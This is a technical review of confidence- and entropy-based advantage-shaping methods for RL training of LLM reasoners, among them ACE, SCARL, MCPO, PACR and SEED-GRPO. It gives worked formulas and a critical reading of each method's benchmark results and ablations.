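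The evidence that UCAS preserves variety is weaker than the evidence that it improves accuracy. If it mainly widened the range of problems a model can solve, its lead over DAPO should grow with the number of attempts allowed, but the lead shrank. It fell from 5.2 points at pass@4 to 4.1 at pass@64 on the AMC competition problems, and from 2.2 points at pass@4 to 0.6 at pass@16 on MATH-500. However, entropy recovered after an early fall, and answers became longer.

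Accuracy on MATH-500 was 80.0%, 80.4% and 78.8% at α = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Varying β from 0.005 to 0.1 gave scores between 78.4% and 80.4%. In the four-seed test, UCAS's scores on this benchmark had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so these differences are too small to pick a best setting with much confidence.

### ACE

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, leave correct answers alone and change only the penalties on wrong ones. Their method is ACE, short for Asymmetric Confidence-aware Error Penalty. It compares the current model with a reference model, which is a fixed copy of the model from before this training. For each wrong answer:

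c = ln(probability under the current model ÷ probability under the reference model)

new advantage = advantage × (1 + α × ln(1 + eᶜ))

The function ln(1 + eᶜ) is called Softplus. It approaches 0 when c is very negative and approaches c when c is large. The default α is 1.

| Kind of error | Log-ratio c | Example | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident: training has made it likelier | above 0 | c = 2 | 3.13 |
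| Exploratory: about as likely as before | near 0 | c = 0 | 1.69 |
| Self-correcting: already becoming less likely | below 0 | c = −3 | 1.05 |

ACE therefore measures a change in confidence, while UCAS and SCARL compare answers within a group. If an error was already likely before training, ACE treats it like any other exploratory error and multiplies its penalty by about 1.69 until training makes it more likely. This matters because the trained models in Yang's study often settled on the base model's most common error.

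Xu and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible because standard training already computes both probabilities. That holds for GRPO with a reference-model penalty. DAPO drops this penalty, so adding ACE to DAPO means loading a second model and running it over the wrong answers.

They also relate ACE to a regulariser, a quantity that training keeps small alongside its main goal. This regulariser is the sum of the Softplus term over wrong answers, weighted by each answer's probability and by GRPO's usual penalty for it. For strongly overconfident errors, it is close to the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another) restricted to those errors. Unlike an ordinary reference-model penalty, it doesn't hold back correct answers that have become likelier.

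The match isn't exact because ACE treats the Softplus factor as a fixed number during the update, while the regulariser's full gradient also includes the effect of changing that factor. ACE therefore applies 76% of the full gradient at c = 3 and 58% at c = 0. Xu and colleagues prefer the weaker update because they expect the full gradient to make training less stable. The theorem also assumes very large groups sampled from the current model.

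### Whether errors grow more confident

The case for ACE rests on the observation that, as ordinary GRPO training went on, a substantial share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's wrong answers became much more likely than under the reference model. To track this, Xu and colleagues sampled 32 answers per held-out question from two Qwen models every 25 training steps. They recorded the share of wrong answers with c above 0 and the average c among those answers. Both were lower with ACE than with GRPO at every checkpoint.

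Some of this growth would appear even if training did nothing to favour errors. The answers come from the trained model, so they are disproportionately ones that it finds likely. The average of c over its errors can be written as

average c = ln(current error rate ÷ reference error rate) + KL divergence between the two models' errors

The divergence can't be negative, and it grows whenever the model's wrong answers change in wording or method. On MATH-500, GRPO cut the error rate of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 37.0% to 26.6%, which makes the logarithm −0.33. A divergence above 0.33 over a whole answer, or about 0.0003 per token for a 1,000-token answer, is then enough to make the average wrong answer look overconfident.

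A fairer check would compare how much c grows for right and wrong answers, or count how often a model returns to the same wrong final answer. Yang did the second and found that trained models settle on repeated errors for a small share of problems. So the problem ACE addresses is real, but the share of errors with positive c probably overstates it.

### ACE's results

Xu and colleagues trained each model five times per method. The table gives pass@32 on MATH-500, with 95% confidence intervals.

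| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with ACE | DAPO | DAPO with ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 93.5 | 91.3 ± 0.5 | 94.3 ± 0.4 | 94.6 ± 0.6 | 96.1 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90.6 | 88.6 ± 0.7 | 91.1 ± 0.5 | 90.4 ± 0.8 | 91.6 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.8 | 79.3 ± 0.8 | 81.5 ± 0.9 | 80.4 ± 0.9 | 82.1 ± 0.9 |

The gains over GRPO are larger than the intervals for all three models. For the two Qwen models, the gains over DAPO are about half as large as those over GRPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain DAPO does about as well as GRPO with ACE. The Llama model scores below its untrained version under every method. Gains in pass@1 are between 0.4 and 1.2 points.

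Adding ACE raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@32 on the 2025 AIME from 33.7% to 36.4% with GRPO and from 37.1% to 38.6% with DAPO. Both gains amount to less than one of the 30 problems. Entropy also fell more slowly with ACE over the first 20 steps, the only ones the paper plots for entropy.

### Does ACE simply punish every error more?

The definition of c uses the log-ratio of the whole answer, but in their experiments Xu and colleagues divide the log-ratio by the number of tokens to make long and short answers comparable. This makes c much smaller.

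Suppose rollout C, with its 200 tokens, had a mean log-probability of −0.15 under the reference model and has −0.10 now. The log-ratio for the whole answer is 10, which would give a factor of 11. Dividing by length reduces the log-ratio to 0.05 and the factor to 1.72. If D's probability hasn't changed, its factor is 1.69, so ACE gives C and D nearly equal advantages of −1.72 and −1.69. A per-token c of 2 would require the answer's tokens to have become about seven times as likely on average, which is impossible if the reference model already assigned them high probability.

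If most values are this close to 0, ACE mainly multiplies every error's advantage by about 1.69. This may matter in practice, although in theory it should hardly matter. Within one question, multiplying the errors' advantages by a constant is equivalent to making the update somewhat larger and shifting all the advantages by a constant, and the shift doesn't change the expected update. Finite groups, clipping and repeated updates on the same batch all break this equivalence. The same theory implies that training only on correct answers to a question should push the model in the same direction on average as training only on wrong ones, but in practice the two behave very differently.

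*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that training on wrong answers alone, without a confidence signal, keeps entropy higher than PPO or GRPO does. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) confirms the effect on entropy, but its models trained only on errors did no better than DAPO on pass@32 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A heavier penalty on all errors could therefore explain much of ACE's gain over GRPO, but it explains the gain over DAPO less convincingly.

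The closest thing to a control is an ablation that replaces Softplus with max(0, c), which leaves the penalty unchanged for errors that haven't become likelier. On MATH-500, pass@32 was 91.3% with GRPO, 93.1% with max(0, c) and 94.3% with Softplus. The extra 1.2 points with Softplus could come from penalizing all errors more, because near c = 0 that is the main difference between the two functions.

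The first 1.8 points are evidence for the selective part of ACE, but they are hard to reconcile with values of c near 0, because at c = 0.05 the ablated version changes a penalty by only 5%. Either c is much larger for some errors, or small differences matter more than their size suggests.

Varying α doesn't separate the effect of ACE's selectivity from the effect of its blanket increase. Pass@32 rose from 91.9% at α = 0.1 to 94.3% at α = 1, then fell to 92.0% at α = 5. If c is near 0, these runs only test constant factors from 1.07 to 4.47. The missing control is a run that multiplies every error's advantage by 1.69, regardless of confidence. Alternatively, rescaling ACE's factors to average 1 over the errors in each group would keep the selectivity and remove the blanket increase.

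### SCARL

SCARL (Sequence Confidence-Aligned Reinforcement Learning) does rescale its factors in this way. Ke and colleagues start from the softmax shares described earlier, which turn the summed log-probabilities of a group into positive numbers that add up to 1. They then compute an "alignment gap", the distance between an answer's share and its outcome:

- correct answer: gap = 1 − share
- wrong answer: gap = share

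The gap is smaller for a correct answer the model was sure of than for one it was unsure of, and the opposite is true for wrong answers. The idea resembles focal loss, which trains classifiers with less weight on examples they already get right.

Ke and colleagues divide each gap by the average gap among answers with the same outcome. In a group of eight, the average share is 1/8, so gaps are around 7/8 for correct answers and 1/8 for wrong ones. Using the gaps directly as weights would shrink the penalties to about an eighth of their size. After the division, every factor is positive at any temperature, so SCARL needs no clamp or limit on its strength. Rescaling also preserves the total reinforcement for correct answers and the total penalty for wrong ones. If all the answers with one outcome have equal confidence, their advantages don't change.

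In the four-rollout example at temperature 5, A and C each have a share of 0.30, and B and D each have 0.20. The correct answers' gaps are 0.70 and 0.80, and dividing them by their average of 0.75 gives factors of 0.93 and 1.07. The wrong answers' gaps are 0.30 and 0.20, and dividing them by their average of 0.25 gives factors of 1.20 and 0.80.

| Method | A: correct, sure | B: correct, unsure | C: wrong, sure | D: wrong, unsure |
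|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| ProGRPO, α = 0.3 | +0.97 | +1.03 | −1.03 | −0.97 |
| UCAS answer weights, α = 0.2 | +0.82 | +1.22 | −1.22 | −0.82 |
| ACE, α = 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.72 | −1.69 |
| SCARL, temperature 5 | +0.93 | +1.07 | −1.20 | −0.80 |

(The ProGRPO row assumes confidences of 0.6 and 0.4 on the least likely tokens and uses the group average as the baseline. The ACE row uses the log-ratios from the calculation above.)

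SCARL rescales updates for errors more than for successes, and the difference grows with group size. In a group of eight where half the successes and half the errors are sure and the rest unsure, it multiplies updates by about 0.97 for sure successes, 1.03 for unsure successes, 1.20 for sure errors and 0.80 for unsure errors. UCAS changes updates for both outcomes by about 20% in the same group. At the group size Ke and colleagues use, SCARL therefore mostly redistributes penalties among errors, although they present it as correcting both outcomes. SCARL leaves a lone success's GRPO advantage unchanged because it has no other correct answer to compare it with, so it doesn't magnify a single lucky guess the way UCAS can.

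### What SCARL's ablations can show

Ke and colleagues ran their ablations on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with GSPO as the base method. Scores are average pass@32 over five mathematics benchmarks, and the untrained model scored 46.6%.

| Variant | Average pass@32 | Change from GSPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 56.4 | |
| Full SCARL, temperature 5 | 57.1 | +0.7 |
| No normalisation within each outcome | 47.0 | −9.4 |
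| Same rule for right and wrong answers | 56.6 | +0.2 |
| Mean log-probability instead of the sum | 55.3 | −1.1 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 55.1 | −1.3 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 55.6 | −0.8 |
| Temperature 2 | 56.2 | −0.2 |
| Temperature 10 | 54.7 | −1.7 |

Removing the normalisation eliminates nearly all the benefit of training. This variant also supports the concern about ACE, because it shows how sensitive training is to the balance between reinforcement and penalties. Shifting that balance lowered performance by more than nine points, while redistributing weight within each outcome raised it by less than one.

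The variant that ignores the outcome gives every answer a gap of 1 minus its share. Ke and colleagues conclude from its score, which is close to GSPO's, that the benefit comes from comparing confidence with the outcome. But in a group of eight, the variant typically changes advantages by only about 3%, for errors as well as successes, so one would expect it to score close to GSPO. A fairer test would raise the penalty for unsure errors by 20%, as SCARL does for sure ones.

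The temperature sweep suggests that the smaller differences are mostly noise. Raising the temperature makes the shares more equal and brings SCARL closer to plain GSPO. At a temperature of 10, updates for wrong answers change by about 10% and those for right answers by about 1%, so the score should be close to plain GSPO's 56.4% or the full method's 57.1%. The actual score was 54.7%. Unless something unusual happens at that setting, chance differences between runs are larger than both the 0.7 points gained by the full method and the 1.1 points lost by using the mean. The score at a temperature of 0.2 is plausibly lower because low-confidence errors then get almost no penalty.

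The wider tests are better evidence. Ke and colleagues fixed the temperature at 5 and added SCARL to four base methods on four models. Average pass@32 improved in 14 of the 16 pairings, with a mean gain of 1.0 points and a largest gain of 2.4. If SCARL had no effect and each pairing were an independent coin toss, 14 or more would improve about 0.2% of the time. The other two pairings lost 0.2 points each. Both used SAPO, a method that replaces hard clipping with a gradual cutoff.

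Ke and colleagues attribute the gains to higher entropy. On their 4-billion-parameter model, SCARL kept entropy above the base method's from step 12 onwards in all four cases. The sizes don't match the gains, however:

| Base method | Final entropy without SCARL | Final entropy with SCARL | Change in pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.035 | 0.050 | +1.4 |
| DAPO | 0.50 | 1.02 | +2.4 |
| GSPO | 0.12 | 0.49 | +1.5 |
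| SAPO | 0.07 | 0.73 | +1.1 |

Entropy rose most with SAPO, where pass@32 improved least. With GRPO, entropy still collapsed, yet pass@32 improved slightly more than with SAPO. Each result comes from a single run, so these differences could be due to chance, but they give little support to the idea that SCARL works mainly by preserving entropy.

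## Placing the signal on single tokens and reasoning steps

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, because the checker marks only the final answer. Over many rollouts, errors in assigning credit average out, because a phrase that appears equally often in right and wrong answers is reinforced as often as it is discouraged. A group of eight rollouts is too small for these errors to average out. Several methods use confidence to vary the advantage within an answer. They all use confidence as a proxy for importance, which the training data doesn't measure.

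### An entropy bonus for single tokens

In *Reasoning with Exploration*, words such as "because" and "however" had higher entropy than other tokens in a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions. So did sentences in which the model checked its work, and sentences unlike anything the base model wrote. The proposed method gives such tokens a bonus:

new advantage = advantage + min(α × entropy, |advantage| ÷ κ)

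For GRPO, α is 0.4 and κ is 2. In a half-correct group, where advantages are +1 and −1, the bonus works out as follows:

| Entropy at the token | Bonus | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | +1.02 | −0.98 |
| 1 | 0.40 | +1.40 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 (capped) | +1.50 | −0.50 |

The cap keeps the bonus from flipping a sign and makes it zero in uniform groups. The software treats the entropy as a fixed number, so no gradient flows through it. The bonus therefore only changes how strongly the update pushes the token the model wrote, whereas a conventional entropy bonus pushes the model to spread its probability more widely. Reinforcing the written token usually makes the model surer of it.

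When half the answers in a group are correct, the formula gives the same bonus at a given position whichever token the model draws there and whether or not the answer is correct. An equal bonus for every token doesn't change the average update, for the same reason that subtracting a fixed baseline from the rewards doesn't. In these groups, the bonus can therefore affect training only through small samples, clipping and repeated updates.

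In lopsided groups, the cap affects right and wrong answers differently, and the bonus no longer cancels. When one answer in eight is correct, a token with entropy 1 gets +3.05 instead of +2.65 in the correct answer, and −0.19 instead of −0.38 in each wrong one. So on hard questions, the method mostly halves the penalty on uncertain tokens.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the bonus raised pass@1 above GRPO's by 0.7 to 3.2 points on all four mathematics benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, pass@256 was 66.7% for the base model, 46.7% after GRPO and 56.7% with the bonus, so the bonus recovered half of what GRPO lost. With the mathematics version of the model, pass@256 rose from 57.4% to 63.6% on the 2025 AIME but fell from 83.3% to 80.0% on the 2024 AIME.

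With the bonus, answers kept getting longer after GRPO's had begun to shorten. Entropy also fell further, to 0.17 at step 2,000, compared with 0.34 for GRPO. This fits Hao and colleagues' finding that such bonuses can make entropy fall faster. "Exploration" here therefore means longer reasoning, not a less certain model.

### Weighting close calls

Entropy can be high at a position where the next token is hardly in doubt. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.92 and 8,000 others share the remaining 0.08 equally. The entropy is about 1.0, which is more than the 0.69 of an even choice between two tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use the gap between the two most likely tokens instead. Their method, MCPO (Margin-Credit Policy Optimization), works in three steps:

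- score = (0.9 − gap) ÷ 0.6, limited to the range from 0 to 1
- weight = 4 to the power of the score if the advantage is positive, and 4 to the power of minus the score if it is negative
- token advantage = advantage × weight ÷ average weight in that answer

A gap of 0.9 or more scores 0, and a gap of 0.3 or less scores 1. Three tokens with gaps of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20 therefore score 0, 0.5 and 1. In a correct answer with an advantage of +1, they get +0.43, +0.86 and +1.71. In a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, the order of the magnitudes reverses, and they get −1.71, −0.86 and −0.43. The training software already computes the distributions the method uses, so no extra pass through the model is needed.

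Liu and colleagues compared MCPO with GRPO in short runs of 200 steps on 2,048 problems. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and averaged scores over six competition benchmarks.

| | MiniCPM5-2B, GRPO | MiniCPM5-2B, MCPO | Qwen3-4B, GRPO | Qwen3-4B, MCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| avg@32 | 29.4 | 36.0 | 23.0 | 27.8 |
| pass@32 | 58.1 | 71.9 | 49.3 | 58.6 |
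| Average answer length (tokens) | 1,208 | 3,275 | 1,621 | 3,697 |

MCPO outperformed GRPO on all eight training sets, five for the smaller model and three for the larger. The 95% interval for the smaller model's gain in avg@32 is 4.1 to 9.0 points. The larger model's gain, measured over three runs, is not statistically significant (t-test, p = 0.083). Most of the improvement came on problems GRPO solved some of the time. Accuracy hardly changed on problems GRPO solved more than 75% of the time, and rose by 2 to 3 points on problems GRPO never solved.

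Answer length complicates the result. Two of the GRPO runs ended with very short answers, averaging 652 and 831 tokens, and MCPO beat those two runs by the largest margins. Across all ten runs of the smaller model, average length and accuracy correlated at 0.87. Liu and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of better credit assignment from that of longer reasoning. They also ran no entropy-based comparison and no control with random scores, so the experiments don't show that the gap is a better measure than entropy, or that it matters which tokens get the credit.

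Another possible explanation is that MCPO changes the total push on an answer's tokens, even though it keeps the answer's average advantage unchanged. The push on a token's own logit is the advantage times (1 − p), where p is the token's probability. If one token in five is a close call with a probability of 0.5 and the rest have a probability of 0.99, then summed over all tokens, MCPO reinforces correct answers about 2.4 times as strongly as GRPO and penalises wrong ones about 0.36 times as strongly.

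Much of this shift cancels out in theory, as the entropy bonus does, but the balance between reinforcement and penalty can matter a great deal in practice, as SCARL's ablation showed. A random-score control wouldn't test the effect of this shift, because random scores are unrelated to p and would leave the balance roughly unchanged. A better control would be GRPO with the advantage multiplied by 2.4 for every correct answer and by 0.36 for every wrong one.

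### Crediting predictable segments

LESS focuses on predictable text rather than high-entropy tokens. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that this text makes up most of a solution, and that some of it follows sound routines while the rest repeats habitual mistakes. The method marks the high-entropy tokens in each answer and treats each run of at least five predictable tokens between them as a segment. It then counts how many correct and wrong answers in the group contain each segment.

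| Part of the answer | Share of the original advantage |
|---|---|
| High-entropy token | all of it |
| Segment found only in correct answers | share of the correct answers that contain it |
| Segment found only in wrong answers | share of the wrong answers that contain it |
| Segment found in both | none |
| Shorter predictable fragment | 1 ÷ number of answers with the same outcome |

If a group has four correct answers and a segment appears in three of them and in no wrong answer, its tokens get 75% of the advantage. If the group also has four wrong answers, a mistake that appears in all four gets the full penalty, and one that appears in only one gets a quarter of it. As written, the formula counts a paraphrase as a different segment, so using the same method in different words earns no credit for the shared method.

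LESS had higher average accuracy than GRPO over six mathematics benchmarks for all three models: 41.1% against 37.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 47.7% against 45.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 42.9% against 40.9% for the general 7B model. Chen, Li and colleagues also measured consistency with worst@32, which counts a problem only if all 32 answers are correct. It rose more than average accuracy did for the two mathematics models, from 6.8% to 12.9% for the 1.5B model and from 13.4% to 21.2% for the 7B model, but only from 10.3% to 11.1% for the general one. Worst@k can rise when a model repeats the same solutions, which is the problem pass@k is meant to detect, so these figures don't show whether LESS preserves rare solutions.

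### Whether uncertain or certain tokens deserve the credit

The table compares the methods on a group of answers, half of which are correct. The certain token has an entropy of 0.05, the uncertain token has an entropy of 1, and one token in five is uncertain.

| Method | Correct, certain | Correct, uncertain | Wrong, certain | Wrong, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
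| Entropy bonus | +1.02 | +1.40 | −0.98 | −0.60 |
| MCPO | +0.63 | +2.50 | −1.18 | −0.29 |
| LESS | 0 to +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 to 0 | −1.00 |

The methods conflict less than their arguments suggest. In correct answers, none of them gives certain tokens more credit than uncertain ones. They differ on wrong answers, where the entropy bonus and MCPO spare uncertain tokens most of the penalty, on the reasoning that a point where the model could have gone another way is worth keeping even if this attempt failed. LESS penalises those tokens in full and reduces the penalty on predictable text instead. UCAS's small token penalty is closer to MCPO's approach, since it falls most heavily on tokens with high logits.

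Chen, Li and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether predictable text is worth training on. One of their baselines, Forking Tokens, trains only on the roughly 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Their method, LESS, also trains on high-entropy tokens but adds selected predictable segments. It scored 2.5, 1.7 and 1.1 points higher than Forking Tokens on the three models, while Forking Tokens beat GRPO by less than a point on each. Predictable text therefore seems worth including if the method can separate useful routines from habitual errors, although all three models are from the Qwen2.5 family.

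None of this shows that uncertain tokens are the important ones, since the uncertainty may be only about wording. A more direct test would stop at an uncertain token, continue the solution many times from each of the two most likely tokens, and compare how often each leads to a correct answer. If the success rates are the same, the choice of token didn't affect correctness and the extra credit was noise.

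### Rewarding a rising answer probability

A method can also give credit to whole reasoning steps, using the reference answer to judge them. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, start a new step at each line break or at the end of each sentence, and merge very short fragments into the step before. After each step, they append a phrase that introduces a final answer and compute the probability the model gives to the correct one. The gain from step k is

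gain = ln P(reference answer after step k) − ln P(reference answer before step k)

Suppose the probability is 0.1 before any reasoning and then 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8 after three steps.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the step | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Gain | +1.10 | −0.41 | +1.39 |
| This gain plus all later gains | +2.08 | +0.98 | +1.39 |

PACR (Progressively Ascending Confidence Reward) has two versions. The sparse version adds 0.9 times the correctness reward to 0.1 times the share of steps with a positive gain. In this example, that share is two out of three. The size of each gain doesn't count, so a trace with trivial gains at a larger share of its steps scores better than this one.

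The dense version gives each step its own advantage. It adds the step's gain to all later gains, discounting distant ones, then rescales the totals for the same step across the group of rollouts so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The step's advantage is 0.1 times its rescaled total plus 0.9 times the correctness advantage.

In the last row of the table, which uses no discount, step 2 gets a positive total even though it lowered the probability, because step 3 raised it by more. This reduces the penalty for a detour but also weakens the link between a step and its credit. Without a discount, the intermediate log probabilities cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and the total for step k is ln P at the end minus ln P before step k. The probability just after step k therefore affects the step's score only when there is a discount.

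The dense signal is never negative. With groups of eight, it is too small to flip the sign of any answer's advantage when the group contains both right and wrong answers. When every answer in the group is wrong, however, the correctness advantage is 0, so the signal reinforces steps in wrong answers and penalises none.

Yoon and colleagues compared both versions with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation or average within each answer. The scores are accuracies averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and three training runs.

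| Model | Dr. GRPO | Sparse PACR | Dense PACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.7 | 42.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.6 | 55.3 | 57.6 |

The dense version did best each time, but the gains depend heavily on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, which account for 2.0 of the smallest model's 2.5-point gain and 2.7 of the 7-billion-parameter model's 3.0-point gain. On the other four benchmarks, these two models improved by about half a point on average.

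### Discouraging answers settled too early

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, use the same kind of curve to detect a different fault. A model may settle on an answer at the start and then write reasoning that has no influence on it, which they call premature confidence. They cut a finished response at eleven evenly spaced points, prompt the model for its answer at each point, and record how often that answer matches its final one. If agreement doesn't rise clearly along the response (a rank correlation below 0.4), they count the response as premature.

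They tested two 32-billion-parameter models on four reasoning benchmarks and used another language model to mark logical flaws in the responses. Premature responses had more flaws on all four benchmarks, but the size of the difference varied widely. They averaged 0.47 flaws on commonsense questions, compared with 0.17 for other responses, and 2.78 on graduate-level science questions, compared with 2.50. On those two benchmarks, premature responses also had more flaws when only correct answers were compared.

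For training, Gai and colleagues cut each rollout at six points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and measure how likely the model is to give the reference answer at each. They call the method progressive confidence shaping:

penalty = η × (0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆)

new advantage = advantage − penalty

Here c₁ to c₆ are the six probabilities and η sets the strength. The method measures confidence step by step but applies the same adjustment to every token in the answer, so it can't single out the step where the model settled too early.

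With four measurements instead of six, evenly spaced weights are 0.5, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.5. The table applies them to the earlier trace and three others.

| Probability of the reference answer | Penalty ÷ η |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 | −0.33 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | −0.38 |
| 0.8 throughout | 0 |
| 0 throughout | 0 |

A negative penalty is a bonus. The detour puts the first trace only 0.05 behind the second, which rises steadily. A correct answer that the model was sure of from the start gets a smaller advantage than one it worked towards, but no actual penalty.

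The last row matters more. When a model immediately settles on a wrong answer, as in rollout C (the sure error), it gives the reference answer a probability near 0 throughout, so the method leaves the rollout's advantage unchanged. Measuring agreement with the model's own answer would detect this error, but Gai and colleagues use the reference answer in training because they can reuse the existing checker. This choice also gives wrong rollouts some credit for coming close to the right answer along the way.

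The most striking result comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. On the harder version, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 19.1% of puzzles after GRPO and 61.1% with the new method. The share of responses with at least one flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Applying the adjustment only to correct answers still produced a gain of 24 points, so credit for near misses doesn't explain all of the improvement.

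The strength in this experiment was η = 0.01, so the adjustment could never exceed 0.009, which is tiny beside any advantage in a group of eight with both right and wrong answers. The GRPO run looks abnormal, since its pass@128 was only 24.0%, barely above its pass@1. The model must have given nearly the same answers every time, and Gai and colleagues describe Countdown runs in which the model stopped reasoning altogether. The new method may have prevented such a collapse, but a 42-point gap between one run that collapsed and one that didn't is weak evidence of how much the method usually helps.

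Gains elsewhere were smaller. Accuracy on easy Countdown puzzles rose from 79.2% to 81.4%, and on a science benchmark it rose by 2.9 to 5.8 points across three Qwen3 models. On 500 difficult mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 32.2% to 35.1% at pass@1 and from 59.1% to 61.3% at pass@512. On two competitions, a smaller model solved two more problems each at pass@64, going from 36.7% to 43.3% on the 2025 AIME and from 10.0% to 16.7% on HMMT. Gai and colleagues used HMMT scores to choose which checkpoint of that model to test, which favours the HMMT result.

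### What step signals need

The token methods use only the model's own distributions. PACR and progressive confidence shaping also need the reference answer, so their signal mixes the model's confidence with outside information about correctness. A checker alone isn't always enough for these two methods, because some tasks have no single reference answer. Different programs can pass the same tests, and a Countdown puzzle can have several valid solutions.

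For Countdown, Gai and colleagues therefore generate ten short answers at each of the six points and check them all, which adds 60 generations per rollout, or 480 for a group of eight. For mathematics and science, they compute the reference answer's probability directly, which takes less computation but depends on how the answer is written. PACR also computes this probability, after every reasoning step, and a training step takes about 1.5 times as much computation as with GRPO. Both methods may work less well for long reasoning, where the reference answer's probability seems to be worse at distinguishing good traces from bad ones.

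### Whether sound reasoning raises confidence steadily

PACR assumes that each sound step should make the right answer more likely. Yoon and colleagues prove a version of this for steps that the model writes after it has been given the reference answer. On average, these steps do not lower the probability of that answer, though individual steps can.

During training the model writes its steps without knowing the answer, so if its probabilities are consistent with one another, the average probability of the reference answer after a step equals the probability before it. For example, if a step moves the probability from 0.3 to either 0.5 or 0.1 with equal chance, the average stays at 0.3, but the average gain in log-probability is −0.29. A rising probability is therefore a sign that a trace is heading towards the reference answer, whether or not the reasoning is sound. A step that states the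 right answer without an argument would get a large gain.

Backtracking is the clearest case where sound reasoning lowers confidence. In the example trace, step 2 might show that the first approach doesn't work. The probability drops from 0.3 to 0.2 at that step, but without it the model might never have reached 0.8. Checking a lucky early guess can have the same effect, because treating the guess as uncertain lowers the probability until the check succeeds.

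The evidence supports only a tendency for the probability to rise during good reasoning. Yoon and colleagues found that it rose on a larger share of steps in correct traces than in wrong ones. Among correct traces, the share was also larger where GPT-5 judged the reasoning coherent. But when they let the dense version penalise steps with below-average totals, training went faster at first and levelled off at a lower accuracy. One explanation is that some penalised steps were useful detours.

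Early confidence can also come from knowledge, since a model that recalls a fact has no reason to become surer as it writes. Gai and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models were more often prematurely confident on chemistry questions, even before reinforcement learning. They interpret this as a weakness that grows with size, but larger models also know more chemistry, which could also explain the trend. The trend also holds among correct answers alone, but those figures can't separate the two explanations.

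The expected gain also depends on the type of step. *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applied PACR to questions about images, where about 31% of steps describe the picture and the rest reason about it. The two types had different ranges of gains, so using a single scale distorted the credit for describing the picture. Scaling them separately raised average accuracy from 52.2% to 52.9% on a 7-billion-parameter model, while splitting the steps at random gave 52.3%. The improvement is small, but it suggests that a low gain may reflect the type of step rather than a fault in it. PACR also uses a single scale for text-only solutions, which mix steps such as setting up a problem, calculating and checking.

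## Using uncertainty across a whole question, including groups with only one outcome

Confidence differs between questions as well as between answers, but normalising within a group removes the differences between questions. Some methods bring these differences back to weight each question in the update. Others use uncertainty to get a training signal from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, where plain GRPO gets none.

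### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. The software sorts the answers into clusters with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the clusters' shares:

semantic entropy = −Σ share × ln(share)

Suppose four of eight rollouts give one final answer, two give a second and two give a third. The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the semantic entropy is 1.04. If all eight answers were different, the entropy would reach its maximum of ln 8, or 2.08. Dividing by this maximum gives a normalised value of 0.5.

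Unlike token entropy, this number doesn't rise when the model words the same answer in different ways. It also doesn't depend on which answer is right, so it is 1.04 whether the correct answer is the one with four rollouts, one of those with two, or none of them.

### Smaller updates for scattered answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEED-GRPO*, argue that scattered answers usually mean a question is beyond the model's current ability. A large update on such a question may fit noise, so they shrink it. They put two rollouts in the same cluster if their final answers are identical, then rescale every advantage in the group:

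new advantage = advantage × f(α × semantic entropy ÷ ln G)

Here G is the number of rollouts. Their best version uses a linear f and α = 0.02. They never give the formula for f, but they say it leaves confident questions unchanged and shrinks the rest, so the natural reading is f(x) = 1 − x. With that formula, the question above gets a weight of 0.99, and the lowest possible weight is 0.98, when all eight answers differ.

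The paper's estimate of semantic entropy also differs from the usual definition because it averages −ln(share) over the clusters without weighting each one by its share. This changes little for a 4–2–2 split (1.16 instead of 1.04), but a 7–1 split gets 1.11 instead of 0.38, so a group with one stray answer scores almost as high as the 4–2–2 split.

Changing the size of an update by at most 2% is very unlikely to explain the reported gains. SEED-GRPO averaged 56.6% over five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 51.4% for its baseline, Dr. GRPO. However, 56.6% is the best result, and the mean over three runs was 54.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. SEED-GRPO also trained for 928 steps, compared with 400 for the baseline. After 384 steps, SEED-GRPO had solved one fewer problem than the baseline on the 2024 AIME and seven more on MATH-500's 500 problems.

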